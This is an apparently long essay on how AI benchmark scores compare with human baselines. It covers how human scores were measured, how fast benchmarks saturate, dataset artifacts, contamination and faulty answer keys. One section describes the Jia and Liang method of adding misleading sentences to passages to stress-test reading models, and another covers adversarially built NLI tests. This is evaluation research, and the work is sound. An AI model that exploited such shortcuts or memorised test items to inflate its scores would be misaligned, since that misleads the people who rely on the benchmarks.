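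Pay may also have affected human scores. Workers on ReCoRD, a test based on news articles, earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain why people scored so far below the best system on that test, 91.7 against 96.4. That is plausible, but none of the studies in their review tested the same task at two rates of pay, so the size of the effect is unknown.

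The way researchers combine people's answers can raise the human score. The WiC baseline of 80% is an average of individual scores, while GLUE and most of SuperGLUE use a majority vote. If five workers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 94% of the time. Real workers tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gain is smaller, but a majority vote still describes a panel of five and not a typical person. A model that matches the panel is probably better than most of its members.

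Because some errors favored the models and others favored people, Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman. They also said that nobody could claim the opposite without better tests of people.

### An estimated expert on MMLU

The human line for MMLU, 89.8%, is an estimate, not a score that any group of people achieved. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated a figure for each subject and then combined them. Where the questions came from a real exam with published results, they used the 95th-percentile score, which only one test-taker in 20 beats. For the US medical licensing exams, this was around 87%. Where they had no such results, they made what they called an "educated guess".

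The imagined expert is therefore very good at 57 subjects, from law to college chemistry. Real specialists might match the estimate in their own field, but hardly anyone could do so across the whole test. The figure is best understood as the score of a large team that gives each question to a strong candidate from the right profession. The guesses add further uncertainty. If they covered half the subjects and were four points too high on average, the true line would be at 87.8%.

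Hendrycks and colleagues also tested crowdworkers without special training, who scored 34.5%, less than ten points above the 25% expected from guessing. The paper reports this in one sentence and doesn't give the number of workers or their pay, so it is hard to know how much effort they made. Even so, it is the only human score the researchers measured for the whole test, and the charts do not use it.

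| AI system in 2020 | MMLU score | As a share of the crowdworkers' 34.5% | As a share of the estimated experts' 89.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3 | 43.9% | 127% | 49% |
| UnifiedQA | 48.9% | 142% | 54% |

The human line on an MMLU chart could represent ordinary crowdworkers or an estimate of expert performance. These are very different comparisons, and readers can't tell which one the chart is making from a caption that says only "human performance". AI already scored above ordinary crowdworkers when the test appeared. The expert estimate is the more useful target because MMLU covers material that people have to study, and few would be impressed by a model that knew more law than someone who had never studied it.

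### The best expert or an ordinary one

When IBM's Deep Blue played chess against Garry Kasparov, everybody knew which human the machine had to beat. Declerck and colleagues contrast this with language research, where the "human baseline" is often a vague estimate. The newer tests on the Stanford chart improve on this by using experts, but experts also differ from one another.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the leading model on MMMU in February 2026, scored 88.2%. Stanford HAI now uses the best expert's 88.6% as the human score, which puts the model at 99.6% of human performance. Measured against the 82.6% Stanford HAI used a year earlier, the model is at 107%. Both percentages could be accurate. If the AI score comes from the best of many models, it seems fair to compare it with the best of many people, but an employer who wants to know how a model compares with the experts it could hire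 would learn more from a typical expert's score.

GPQA Diamond raises a similar problem. The 81.2% on the Stanford chart is the score of "expert human validators", people who helped to check the questions. If a test's creators tend to drop questions that the validators get wrong, the validators will score higher on the remaining questions than equally qualified newcomers would. Another figure cited for experts on the same questions is about 70%. The best AI score of 2025, 93.0%, is above both figures. It is 115% of the higher one, a lead of about 12 points, and 133% of the lower one, a lead of about 23 points.

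Time limits can matter as much as expertise. Stanford HAI reports that on LongBench v2, a test of questions about very long documents, human experts scored 53.7% with 15 minutes per question, and the best model scored 57.7%. A person with a whole afternoon would probably do better, so the model's four-point lead is over hurried experts. That may still be the right comparison for someone who needs an answer in 15 minutes.

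Reports by AI companies often leave out such details. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, after consulting 23 experts. They point out that a report may describe a model as "above human average" without clearly defining how expert those humans were. Their standard asks three things about any human baseline:

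- who the people were and how the testers recruited them
- how they scored, and how their test differed from the AI's
- how the testers got them to perform as well as they could

Under the standard, a developer with no human baseline should give a reason and another point of comparison. GLUE and SuperGLUE meet the standard fairly well because they report how the humans were recruited, trained and paid. MMLU's crowdworker score meets it poorly, as do GSM8K and HumanEval, which have no human score.

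### When a rough baseline is good enough

A defender of the charts can reply that none of this matters much once AI is far past the line. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chart caption that gives 38% as the score of people with PhDs or equivalent experience on its biology questions, while its text gives an average of 40–50% for biology PhD holders. It also reports that models have "far surpassed" this level. If a model scores 80%, say, it makes little difference whether the experts are at 38% or 50%.

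The reply also works when AI is far below the human line. Stanford HAI gives two different human scores, 90.1% and 90.7%, for ClockBench, a test of reading clock faces. The best model in its chart scored 50.6%, which is far below the human score whichever figure is right.

How well the argument holds for a particular test depends on how far AI is from the line and how far the line could reasonably move:

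| Test and AI result | AI's lead over the published baseline, in points | Another possible baseline | AI's lead over that baseline, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, best of 2025 | +11.8 | 70% (lower expert figure) | +23 |
| ImageNet, best systems (about 99%) | About +4 | 97.6% (either of two annotators right) | About +1 |
| GLUE, July 2019 | +1.3 | 87.6 (linguists on one task) | +0.8 |
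| BoolQ, best system in 2023 | +3.4 | 95% (top of the margin of error) | About −3 |
| MMMU, February 2026 | −0.4 | 82.6% (2025 report) | +5.6 |
| MMLU, largest GPT-3 | −45.9 | 34.5% (crowdworkers) | +9.4 |

AI stays ahead in the first three rows. On BoolQ and MMMU, the gap is small enough for an ordinary change in the baseline to reverse the result. On MMLU, the result also reverses, even though GPT-3 was far below the published line. A large gap makes a comparison less sensitive to errors in measuring one group of people, but it doesn't determine which group the line should represent.

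Because scores can't exceed 100%, a model can beat the MMLU expert estimate of 89.8% by at most 10.2 points, so the uncertainty in that estimate is never negligible. On a test where humans score low, such as the institute's biology questions, a model's lead can grow too large for any plausible correction to the human score to erase.

When a human baseline is rough, the date AI passed it is uncertain, even if AI has clearly passed it. The uncertainty is greatest where AI improves slowly. On ImageNet, AI took three years to get from the level of the median untrained person to that of the first trained annotator. On GPQA Diamond, the best score rose by 48.9 points between 2023 and 2024. At a steady pace over one year, AI would have covered the 11 points between the two expert figures in less than three months.

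## Why newer benchmarks are passed sooner

The chart's most quoted message is about how long AI takes to pass human performance after a test is released. Kiela and colleagues wrote in 2021 that machines once needed decades to do this but now routinely did it within a few years. Others have since made the claim stronger. Stanford HAI wrote in its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* that benchmarks were saturating at an increasing speed, and in its 2026 edition that tests meant to be challenging for years now saturate in months.

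The dates fit the original claim better than the later ones:

| Test | Year it appeared | Year AI passed the human baseline | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 | About 2016 | 18 years |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 2015 | 6 years |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2016 | 2017 | 1 year |
| VQA (questions about pictures) | 2017 | 2020 | 3 years |
| GLUE | 2018 | 2019 | 1 year |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 2018 | 2019 | 1 year |
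| SuperGLUE | 2019 | 2021 | 1.7 years |
| aNLI (choosing the likelier explanation of an event) | 2019 | 2021 or 2022 | 2 or 3 years |
| MMLU | 2020 | 2023 | 3 years |
| MATH (school competition problems) | 2021 | 2024 | 3.5 years |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | 2024 | 1 year |
| MMMU | 2023 | 2025, on the older baseline | 2 years |
| OSWorld | 2024 | 2026 | 2 years |

The wait before a benchmark was passed fell from 18 years for MNIST to about one year for SQuAD 1.1, and it has not shortened since. The median is about a year and a half for the six tests from 2016 to 2019, and about two years for the five newer ones. "A few years" is therefore right for recent benchmarks, but "decades" for older ones is based on only two curves, MNIST and Switchboard.

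Some of these dates are imprecise. Stanford HAI dates crossings by year, so rounding can add or remove most of a year from a short wait. Its 2023 report put the aNLI crossing in 2022, but Stanford HAI moved it to 2021 in the next edition. Contextual AI also wrote that AI overtook SuperGLUE faster than GLUE, which seems to be a mistake. AI took about 15 months to pass the human baseline on GLUE and about 20 months on SuperGLUE, from May 2019 to January 2021, when Microsoft's DeBERTa model passed it.

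### Tests that arrive just before a leap

MATH was released in March 2021 and GPQA Diamond in November 2023, and AI passed the human baseline on both in the second half of 2024. It did so because of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which were trained to work through a problem at length before answering. MATH took three and a half years to pass and GPQA Diamond took one, mainly because GPQA Diamond was released later. When one improvement lets AI pass many tests at once, the newest tests have the shortest time between release and passing, regardless of the pace of progress.

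New benchmarks get a serious attempt sooner now that one model can take almost any test. The systems that first passed GLUE had trained on thousands of examples from its tasks, and each new test required more training of this kind, whereas a general model can answer the questions without it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists a GPQA Diamond score of 35% for Anthropic's Claude 2, which was released four months before the test. General models remove the delay before the first serious attempt, but they don't explain how quickly scores rise afterwards.

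Another possible explanation is that newer tests start closer to the human line. If this were the main reason for short waits, AI should pass the tests with the smallest initial gaps first. It has not done so:

| Test | Gap between AI and humans at release, in points | Wait in years | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | About 20 | 1.7 | 12 |
| MMLU | 41 | 3.2 | 13 |
| MATH | 83 | 3.5 | 24 |
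| GPQA Diamond | 42 | 1.1 | 39 |
| OSWorld | 60 | 1.9 | 32 |

AI closed a 60-point gap on OSWorld in about the time it took to close a 20-point gap on SuperGLUE. This is the best evidence in the crossing dates that progress has sped up. It is still rough, because a percentage point on one test is not equal to a point on another, and because all five are tests that AI passed. The MATH gap also depends on which models its creators tried. Their best result, 6.9%, came from GPT-2, which was already two years old.

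Developers may also work hardest on famous tests, and their training data may contain the questions. If so, AI should improve more slowly on obscure tests of similar difficulty. After allowing for age, Akhtar and colleagues found no significant link in their 60 benchmarks between saturation and two measures of fame: citations (a correlation of 0.22, p = 0.12) and appearances in developers' reports (0.05, p = 0.73). However, they had chosen most of the 60 because developers used them often, so the sample contains few obscure tests to compare with the famous ones.

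### What the last year on the chart does

A chart's final year limits how long a delay it can show between a benchmark's release and AI passing human performance. A chart that ends in 2023 can show AI passing a 2021 benchmark only if that took two years or less. It would show AI passing MNIST, which dates from 1998, even if that had taken 25 years.

Suppose that the pace never changes, and that for every test AI is equally likely to need one, two, three, four, five or six years. A chart ending in 2023 would then show this:

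| Year the test appeared | Longest wait that can show | Share of tests with a crossing | Average wait for those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6 years | 100% | 3.5 years |
| 2019 | 4 years | 67% | 2.5 years |
| 2021 | 2 years | 33% | 1.5 years |
| 2022 | 1 year | 17% | 1 year |

In this hypothetical case, the average wait before AI passes human performance falls from 3.5 years to one, even though AI passes new tests no faster than old ones. The average for new tests leaves out the slow cases because AI has not passed those tests yet. Similarly, a chart ending in 2023 leaves out the wait of three and a half years for MATH, a real benchmark, because AI did not pass human performance on it until 2024.

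A chart maker can avoid the problem by calculating the share of tests that AI passes within two years of release, leaving out any test younger than that. In the example, that share is one third for 2015, 2019 and 2021, which correctly shows no change. The chart maker can also include the tests AI hasn't yet passed, recording the wait for each as at least the test's current age. Medical researchers do this for patients who are still alive when a study ends.

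The cut-off makes recent benchmarks appear to have been passed sooner, but it doesn't explain why MNIST took 18 years when newer benchmarks took one. Part of the explanation may be that the old tests people remember are the ones that lasted. If machines had mastered a handwriting test within a year in 1999, it would probably not be famous enough to plot today. Only two curves on the 2021 chart start before ImageNet's, too few to show how long benchmarks typically lasted at the time.

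### Tests the charts leave out

Contextual AI plotted a test that AI had not passed, BIG-Bench Hard. Report writers drop other tests before readers can see them. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli, a member of the AI Index steering committee, said the team had analysed about 50 benchmarks and included just over 20 in that year's report. The team left some out because their scores had barely changed. In 2024 Stanford HAI listed 15 more benchmarks that it had stopped covering, 12 of which had shown no improvement since 2022.

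Stanford HAI gave saturation as the reason, but the list includes both tests that AI had passed and tests on which scores had stalled. AI had been above the human line for years on SuperGLUE, which is on the list. SST-5, also listed, asks a system to rate sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale, and after nine years the best score was 59.8%. Perhaps people disagree so much about the ratings that no system could do much better, or perhaps researchers lost interest.

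Stanford HAI dropped three tests from its human-comparison chart between the 2024 and 2026 editions. AI had passed two of them, aNLI and SQuAD 1.1, but was still behind humans in the 2024 edition on the third, VCR, which tests common sense about pictures. The removals are not strong evidence of bias, since AI had passed most of the dropped tests. But AI has now passed all six tests that appear in both editions, so a reader of the newer chart sees no older test on which AI is still behind.

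A chart of a dozen famous tests can't show how common such cases are. For *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues collected results for 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks from the website Papers With Code. Only 1,935, about half, had results from three or more dates, and the rest had too few to show much of a trend.

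The researchers then took the benchmarks with at least five record scores spread over at least a year, and used an algorithm to group the curves of those scores by shape. The 654 benchmarks produced 1,079 curves because some have several scoring measures.

| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Long flat stretch, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

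Ott and colleagues concluded that many benchmarks quickly stagnate or saturate, especially recent ones. Their method doesn't distinguish between the two. A curve may go flat because scores have reached the ceiling, because the technology is stuck or because researchers have moved on. The method also rescales each curve to its own lowest and highest scores, so a climb from 60% to 62% can look the same as one from 20% to 95%. The analysis has no human baselines, so it can't show how long AI took to reach human performance, as the chart does. The 241 benchmarks whose scores rose late are a good reason not to assume that a test that seems stuck will stay that way.

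The data are also missing many results. Ott and colleagues read a random sample of 365 of the 7,595 papers connected with 20 benchmarks and found 14 with record scores. That implies about 291 such papers in total, of which Papers With Code had 95, or roughly a third. Because this estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true coverage could be anywhere from a fifth to a half. Some curves may look flat only because their latest results are missing.

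The study gives another reason to think that the famous charts show unusually short waits. Of 20 heavily used datasets, 35% had their own public leaderboard, while none of 20 little-used ones did. GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD all had leaderboards on which research groups competed for first place. AI probably passes such tests sooner than tests that few people work on.

### Which design choices delay saturation

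Akhtar and colleagues studied how long tests stay useful rather than when AI outscores people. They treat the top models as statistically indistinguishable when the first leads the fifth by no more than 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% threshold. This alone counts as stagnation, while saturation also requires scores near the test's ceiling.

Nobody knows the practical ceiling of most tests, so Akhtar and colleagues used the best score any model had achieved. This puts the leading model at the ceiling by definition and any close rivals near it, so their saturation index measures only how close the models' scores are to each other. LiveBench, a test that regularly gets new questions, has an index of 0.99 even though its best models score only about 79%, which they suggest is stagnation. The count of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60 therefore probably includes some on which models have stalled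 below the practical ceiling. They give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation that a breakthrough can end.

To find out what makes a test last, 23 researchers recorded the age, size, format and origin of every benchmark.

| Design choice | Link with saturation | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the questions private | None found | Weak, since only four of the 60 tests were private |
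| Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice | None found | Fair, with 31 and 28 tests of similar age |
| Avoiding questions built from templates | No significant difference (p = 0.10) | Limited, with only 14 template-based tests |
| Using several languages | Less saturation | Weak, because these tests were 16 months younger on average |
| Having experts write the questions | Less saturation at similar ages | Suggestive, though the groups differed in age overall |
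| Using more questions | Less saturation | Partly built into the index |

The private-test result has attracted attention because many people expect secrecy to protect a test. Akhtar and colleagues sensibly advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone, but four tests are too few to show that it makes no difference.

The result for test size also needs care, because the index is calculated from the standard error, which depends on the number of questions. With the paper's square-root adjustment, a test with 16 times as many questions has half the standard error. If the models' scores stay the same, an index of 0.78 drops to 0.37, and the label changes from "high" to "moderate". Larger tests do distinguish better between models with similar scores, but the finding doesn't show that models take longer to master them.

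A test's age made less difference to saturation than one might expect. Akhtar and colleagues classed 42.9% of the tests under two years old as saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, a difference that could easily be chance. The high figure for young tests fits Stanford HAI's remark about tests that saturate in months. However, the study looked at only one point in time. Showing that saturation now comes sooner would require knowing when each of the older tests became saturated.

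Stanford HAI's own example is a poor fit. Models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, but Akhtar and colleagues found that the top five models were still 11.4 points apart. The benchmark's index was 0.22, in the "low" band.

A benchmark can become saturated long after AI passes its human baseline. On GPQA Diamond, AI passed the baseline in December 2024, only 13 months after the benchmark's release. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), published 17 months later, describes GPQA as having "remarkable staying power" but concludes that it is now saturated.

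### Whether AI has sped up

A direct test of faster progress would put old and new models on one scale and ignore both release dates and human baselines. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this with four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks
- the time horizon of the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time
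- an index of several mathematics tests
- an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the results up to a given date, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity. They checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added more data and repeated this. This is a stricter test than finding the curve that best fits past results, because a flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly.

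Three of the four measures had accelerated. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its results best. Models get only five attempts there and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained them for such conditions. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. This supports two of the explanations. Progress did speed up, and it seems to have done so most in the areas developers targeted. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before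 the reasoning models, so a change there would be hard to detect.

The acceleration from reasoning models began in 2024, but the wait between a benchmark's release and AI passing human performance on it had already fallen to about a year by 2017. Reasoning models can help explain why AI passed human performance on MATH and GPQA Diamond within months of each other, but not why it did so much sooner after release on GLUE than on MNIST.

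Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) also lists acceleration first among its findings. Its evidence includes a rise in SWE-bench Verified scores from 60% to nearly 100% in one year. That is very fast progress, but one year's gain can't show acceleration without the previous year's gain for comparison.

### Flat curves near the ceiling

The method behind Epoch AI's mathematics index also helps to explain why curves level off. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, and then gives the chance of a correct answer as

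P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take a test on which every question has a = 1 and b = 0, and let ability grow by exactly one unit a year:

| Year | Ability | Expected score | Gain over the year, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
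| 2 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 3 |

Ability grows at a constant rate, but the yearly gain in score falls from 23 points to 3. If ability had grown twice as fast in the final year, the score would have reached 99% instead of 98%. On a test of 500 questions, that difference is hard to distinguish from chance. A model can therefore improve at a steady or even rising pace while its score curve flattens.

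Scores flattened this way in 2022. The best ImageNet result, counting only a system's first choice of label, rose by 0.1 percentage points to 91.0%, and the median gain across the benchmarks in Stanford HAI's 2023 report was 4%. A year later, Stanford HAI said such flat scores could mean that AI's abilities had plateaued or that researchers had moved to harder problems. The large gain on GPQA Diamond between 2023 and 2024 is strong evidence against a general plateau.

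A flat curve near the ceiling doesn't show whether progress has continued or stopped, since it would look much the same in both cases. Only a test on which the best models still fail many questions can show which, and such tests are becoming harder to build. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks have traditionally used text-only questions that are easy to grade, that experts can answer within hours, and on which experts beat AI. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of these features. If designers give up the last, AI may already score above the human line when the test is released, so there would be no gap between release and passing to measure.

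## What a score above the human line shows about the skill tested

A model that outscores people on a reading test has matched the answer key more often than they did, on those questions and under those conditions. Whether it also reads better depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well the test measures the ability it was designed to measure. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what the test covered and whether the two match. They use GPQA as their example because people often cite its science questions to support inflated claims about AI reasoning.

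A narrow claim, such as "this model reads short passages better than crowdworkers", is easier to support than a broad one, but it can still be wrong. The model may rely on clues that have little to do with reading, its training data may have included the questions, or the answer key may contain mistakes.

### Labels from half a question

In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The second sentence alone should not be enough to tell. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone, using only its words and pairs of neighbouring words. On SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, it chose the right label 67.0% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would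 have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, one of the tasks in GLUE, it scored about 53%, against about 35% for the most common label.

The clues came from the way people had written the pairs. Crowdworkers received a first sentence and had to write a second one of each kind. In one example, the first sentence described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The sentence that followed from it mentioned "at least three people", the uncertain one said she was selling sticks to provide for her family, and the contradiction said she was not taking money for them. Across the dataset, workers tended to drop details in sentences that had to follow from the first, add a reason in uncertain ones, and use words like "nobody" or "never" in contradictions. Length was also a clue, since half of the second sentences in SNLI with at least 12 words were uncertain ones.

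Clues like these could lift a system over the human line even if it understands the pairs no better than people do. Suppose a person and a system can each work out 80% of the pairs. The person guesses on the other 20%, gets a third of those right and scores 86.7%. If the clues let the system get two-thirds of that 20% right, it scores 93.3%.

Gururangan and colleagues tested how much the leading models depended on the clues by dividing each test into "easy" pairs, which their one-sentence classifier had labeled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had mislabeled. The best of three models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on the clues and were less capable than researchers had thought.

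The gap supports that conclusion, but the 72.7% is evidence that the models did more than follow clues, because a system that used only the classifier's clues would have got every hard pair wrong. Some hard pairs may also be difficult for people, but the study did not test people on them, so how far the human score would have fallen is unknown.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that sentence pairs written by language models also contain clues that give away the answer from one sentence alone. Classifiers trained on these pairs did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so different models may leave similar clues.

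### A false answer in the passage

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested whether models that did well on SQuAD could tell the sentence that answers a question from one that merely resembles it. They added a distracting sentence to the end of each passage:

1. A program changed the question so that it asked about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
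2. It chose a false answer of a suitable type, such as "Central Park".
3. It turned the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and rejected any sentence that conflicted with the true answer.

The researchers added a sentence that left the right answer unchanged, so a careful reader could ignore it. They tried up to five such sentences on each question and kept the one that lowered the model's score most. The average F1 score, which here measures how many words an answer shares with the key, fell from 75.4 to 36.4 across 16 published models.

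People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but Jia and Liang attribute most of this drop to their procedure. When several groups of people answer versions of one question and only the worst result counts, ordinary mistakes look like confusion. With one distracting sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2, a loss of 3.4 points, while the 16 models averaged 46.6, a loss of about 29.

None of these models had passed the human line of 91.2, and the best SQuAD system at the time scored 84.7. The experiment shows that a model could do fairly well on SQuAD while confusing a relevant sentence with a similar one, but the later systems that outscored people may not have had the same weakness.

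### Failures of older models

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, made this objection to a whole body of research. Bowman knew the problems with high scores, having helped to create SNLI and co-write the study of its one-sentence clues. "Underclaiming" means implying that the best systems are less capable than they are. Many papers cited Jia and Liang's results as facts about current AI, although the models they tested came before modern pretraining, in which a language model learns from a lot of general text before it learns the task.

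Newer models did much better on the same altered passages. In this table, the human scores come from Jia and Liang and the rest from Bowman:

| F1 score | Original passages | Most harmful added sentence | One random added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (2017) | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base (2018) | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base (2019) | 89 | 69 | 77 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

With a random sentence added, the best model fell 50 points short of a perfect score, and two years later the best model fell 23 points short. The added sentence still lowered XLNet-Base's score by 12 points, compared with 3.4 for people, so the weakness had shrunk but not disappeared. Both newer models were the smaller versions, and the larger ones might have done better.

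Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers on the limits of pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT. Relying on older models can reverse a conclusion. On a common-sense task in SuperGLUE, BERT did slightly worse than chance when it had few examples to learn from, while DeBERTa, the model that later took SuperGLUE past its human baseline, scored 96%.

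Bowman acknowledged that hype was a problem, and gave an announcement of human parity in machine translation as a clear case. Bowman's argument is about what an older model's failure can prove. Jia and Liang's experiment is still good evidence about SQuAD, because it found a serious weakness in models that scored around 80 on the test. But researchers can find out whether a newer model shares the weakness only by testing that model.

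### Adversarial NLI, then and now

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) tried to build a test that models could not solve with shortcuts, an approach Dynabench later adopted. The test pairs passages with sentences that fooled a strong model and that people other than their writers had checked. The target model was BERT in the first of three rounds. The later rounds targeted groups of models trained on data from the earlier rounds, using RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT.

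The targets became harder to fool. In the first round, 18.3% of the sentences that people wrote led to a confirmed error, compared with 8.6% in the third. The errors that remained were hard for other models too:

| Accuracy on Adversarial NLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Best models at release (2019) | 73.8% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| PaLM 2-L, shown one example | 73.1% | 63.4% | 67.1% |
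| T5-3B, prompted for explanations | 81.8% | 72.5% | 74.8% |

The last two rows come from HyperAI's *Natural Language Inference On Anli Test*, a collection of published results. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models with only general pretraining, and none exceeded 70% on the third round. Few developers report a score on this test, so the table stops well before the strongest models of 2026. Even so, the claim that models can't exceed 50% in the later rounds is years out of date.

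Bowman also objected that if a test consists of one model's mistakes, that model must score zero, however capable it is. This applies to both the early and the later scores. BERT did score exactly 0.0% on the first round. Models that resemble that model will also do badly, which may be why XLNet, a different kind of model, beat RoBERTa on the second and third rounds. Bowman pointed out that collecting the questions where a careful person disagreed with the majority would likewise produce a test on which that person scored 0%.

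Scores of 48% and 75% therefore don't show what fraction of a human skill the models had. The rise from one to the other is more informative, because the questions stayed the same. Some of it may come from newer models being less like the old targets, but that could hardly explain a rise of more than 26 points on a test with three possible answers.

Human disagreement also affects ordinary tests. Madaan and colleagues looked at 40 MultiNLI questions that the largest Llama model had supposedly got wrong, and every one left some room for interpretation. In one case, 31 of 100 people had chosen the model's answer. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) gives results for three GPT-5.6 models on MultiNLI pairs that 100 people had labelled. The models matched the majority on about 70% of the pairs under the loosest requirement for human agreement, and on 98%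 to 100% of the pairs with the strongest agreement.

Most of these models' apparent errors are therefore on pairs that people disagree about. On such pairs, as with SQuAD's alternative answers, a model can outscore people by predicting the most popular choice, even if it reads no better than they do.

### New photographs for an old test

In the ImageNet comparison by Shankar and colleagues, five trained people took the full test. The comparison also used ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs that other researchers had collected by following the original procedure. The people were equally accurate on both sets, but every model did worse on the new one. On the 590 categories of objects, the human lead over the best model grew from 4% to 10%.

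Because people took both tests, the experiment rules out the explanation that the new photographs were harder for everyone. Whether a model scores above people can depend on which photographs are in the test. If a model is two points ahead of people on the old set and loses five points on the new one while people lose none, it ends up three points behind.

The models had still made real progress. Those that did better on the original photographs generally did better on the new ones too, which would be surprising if their developers had only tuned them to the old test. But the original set overstated how well the models of 2020 compared with people.

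### Problems the model may have seen

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data, is a particular worry for GSM8K because its school arithmetic problems have been public since 2021. To check for it, researchers at the company Scale AI wrote over a thousand new problems of the same kind in 2024, a set called GSM1k. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and the models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops. But the leading models showed little sign of a drop.

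A team at Apple rewrote existing GSM8K problems the same year. Changing the names and numbers lowered scores, and adding a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered them by up to 65%. The effect of the added clause is more like that of Jia and Liang's distracting sentence than like contamination, because a model can fail on the clause without having seen the original problem. As with SQuAD, these results may not hold for later models.

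Simple arithmetic limits how much memorising can add to a score. If a model would honestly get a share *a* of the questions right and has memorised the answers to a random share *c*, its score rises by

c × (1 − a)

A model that would score 85% without memorising any answers gains 1.5 points if it has memorised a tenth of them. To gain 8 points, it would have to memorise more than half. A model that would otherwise score 40% gains 6 points from memorising a tenth. Contamination can therefore greatly distort the early part of a curve, but near the top it matters mainly when the AI and human scores are close. On GSM8K, nobody can say whether contamination pushed a model's score past the human line, because the human score on the chart is so hard to trace.

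Another check is to search the training data for the test questions. Madaan and colleagues trained two models from scratch and measured how much of each NLI test question overlapped with the training text in runs of eight tokens (words or parts of words). Removing the overlapping questions barely changed the scores. The method can miss reworded questions. It can also flag questions whose labels the model may never have seen, because many of the first sentences in these tests came from public sources.

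Outsiders usually can't search the training data of commercial models. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 critics said Meta may have trained Llama 4 on test data, which Meta disputed.

### How many answer keys are wrong

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) includes two examples of wrong answers in benchmark answer keys. In a GSM8K problem about the total raised by four girls, the amounts are $750, $430, $700 and $300, which add up to $2,180, but the key gives $2,280. In an MMLU economics question, the key defines a "parsimonious" model as one that "includes too many variables", which is the opposite of the right answer.

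Reading thousands of questions to find such faults is slow, so Truong and colleagues used models' results to decide where experts should look first. If a test measures one skill, models that get one question right should tend to get the others right. A question that strong models get wrong and weak ones get right is suspicious. It may still be a good question that needs a different skill, so experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions on each of nine tests.

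Their measure, Precision@50, is the share of those 50 questions that turned out to be faulty. It measures how well the method finds faults, not how common they are in the whole test. The 2026 AI Index nevertheless reports "invalid question rates" of 2% for MMLU's mathematics questions and 42% for GSM8K, on a chart whose axis is labelled Precision@50.

The numbers on that chart do not fit its axis either. One question in 50 is 2%, so every result should be an even number, but the chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. The likeliest explanation is that Stanford HAI printed the number of faulty questions with a percent sign. For GSM8K, 42 out of 50 is 84%, exactly the highest precision that Truong and colleagues report. If that reading is right, the results were:

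| Test | Questions in the test | Faulty among the 50 reviewed | Precision@50 | Smallest possible share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 997 | 42 | 84% | 4.2% |
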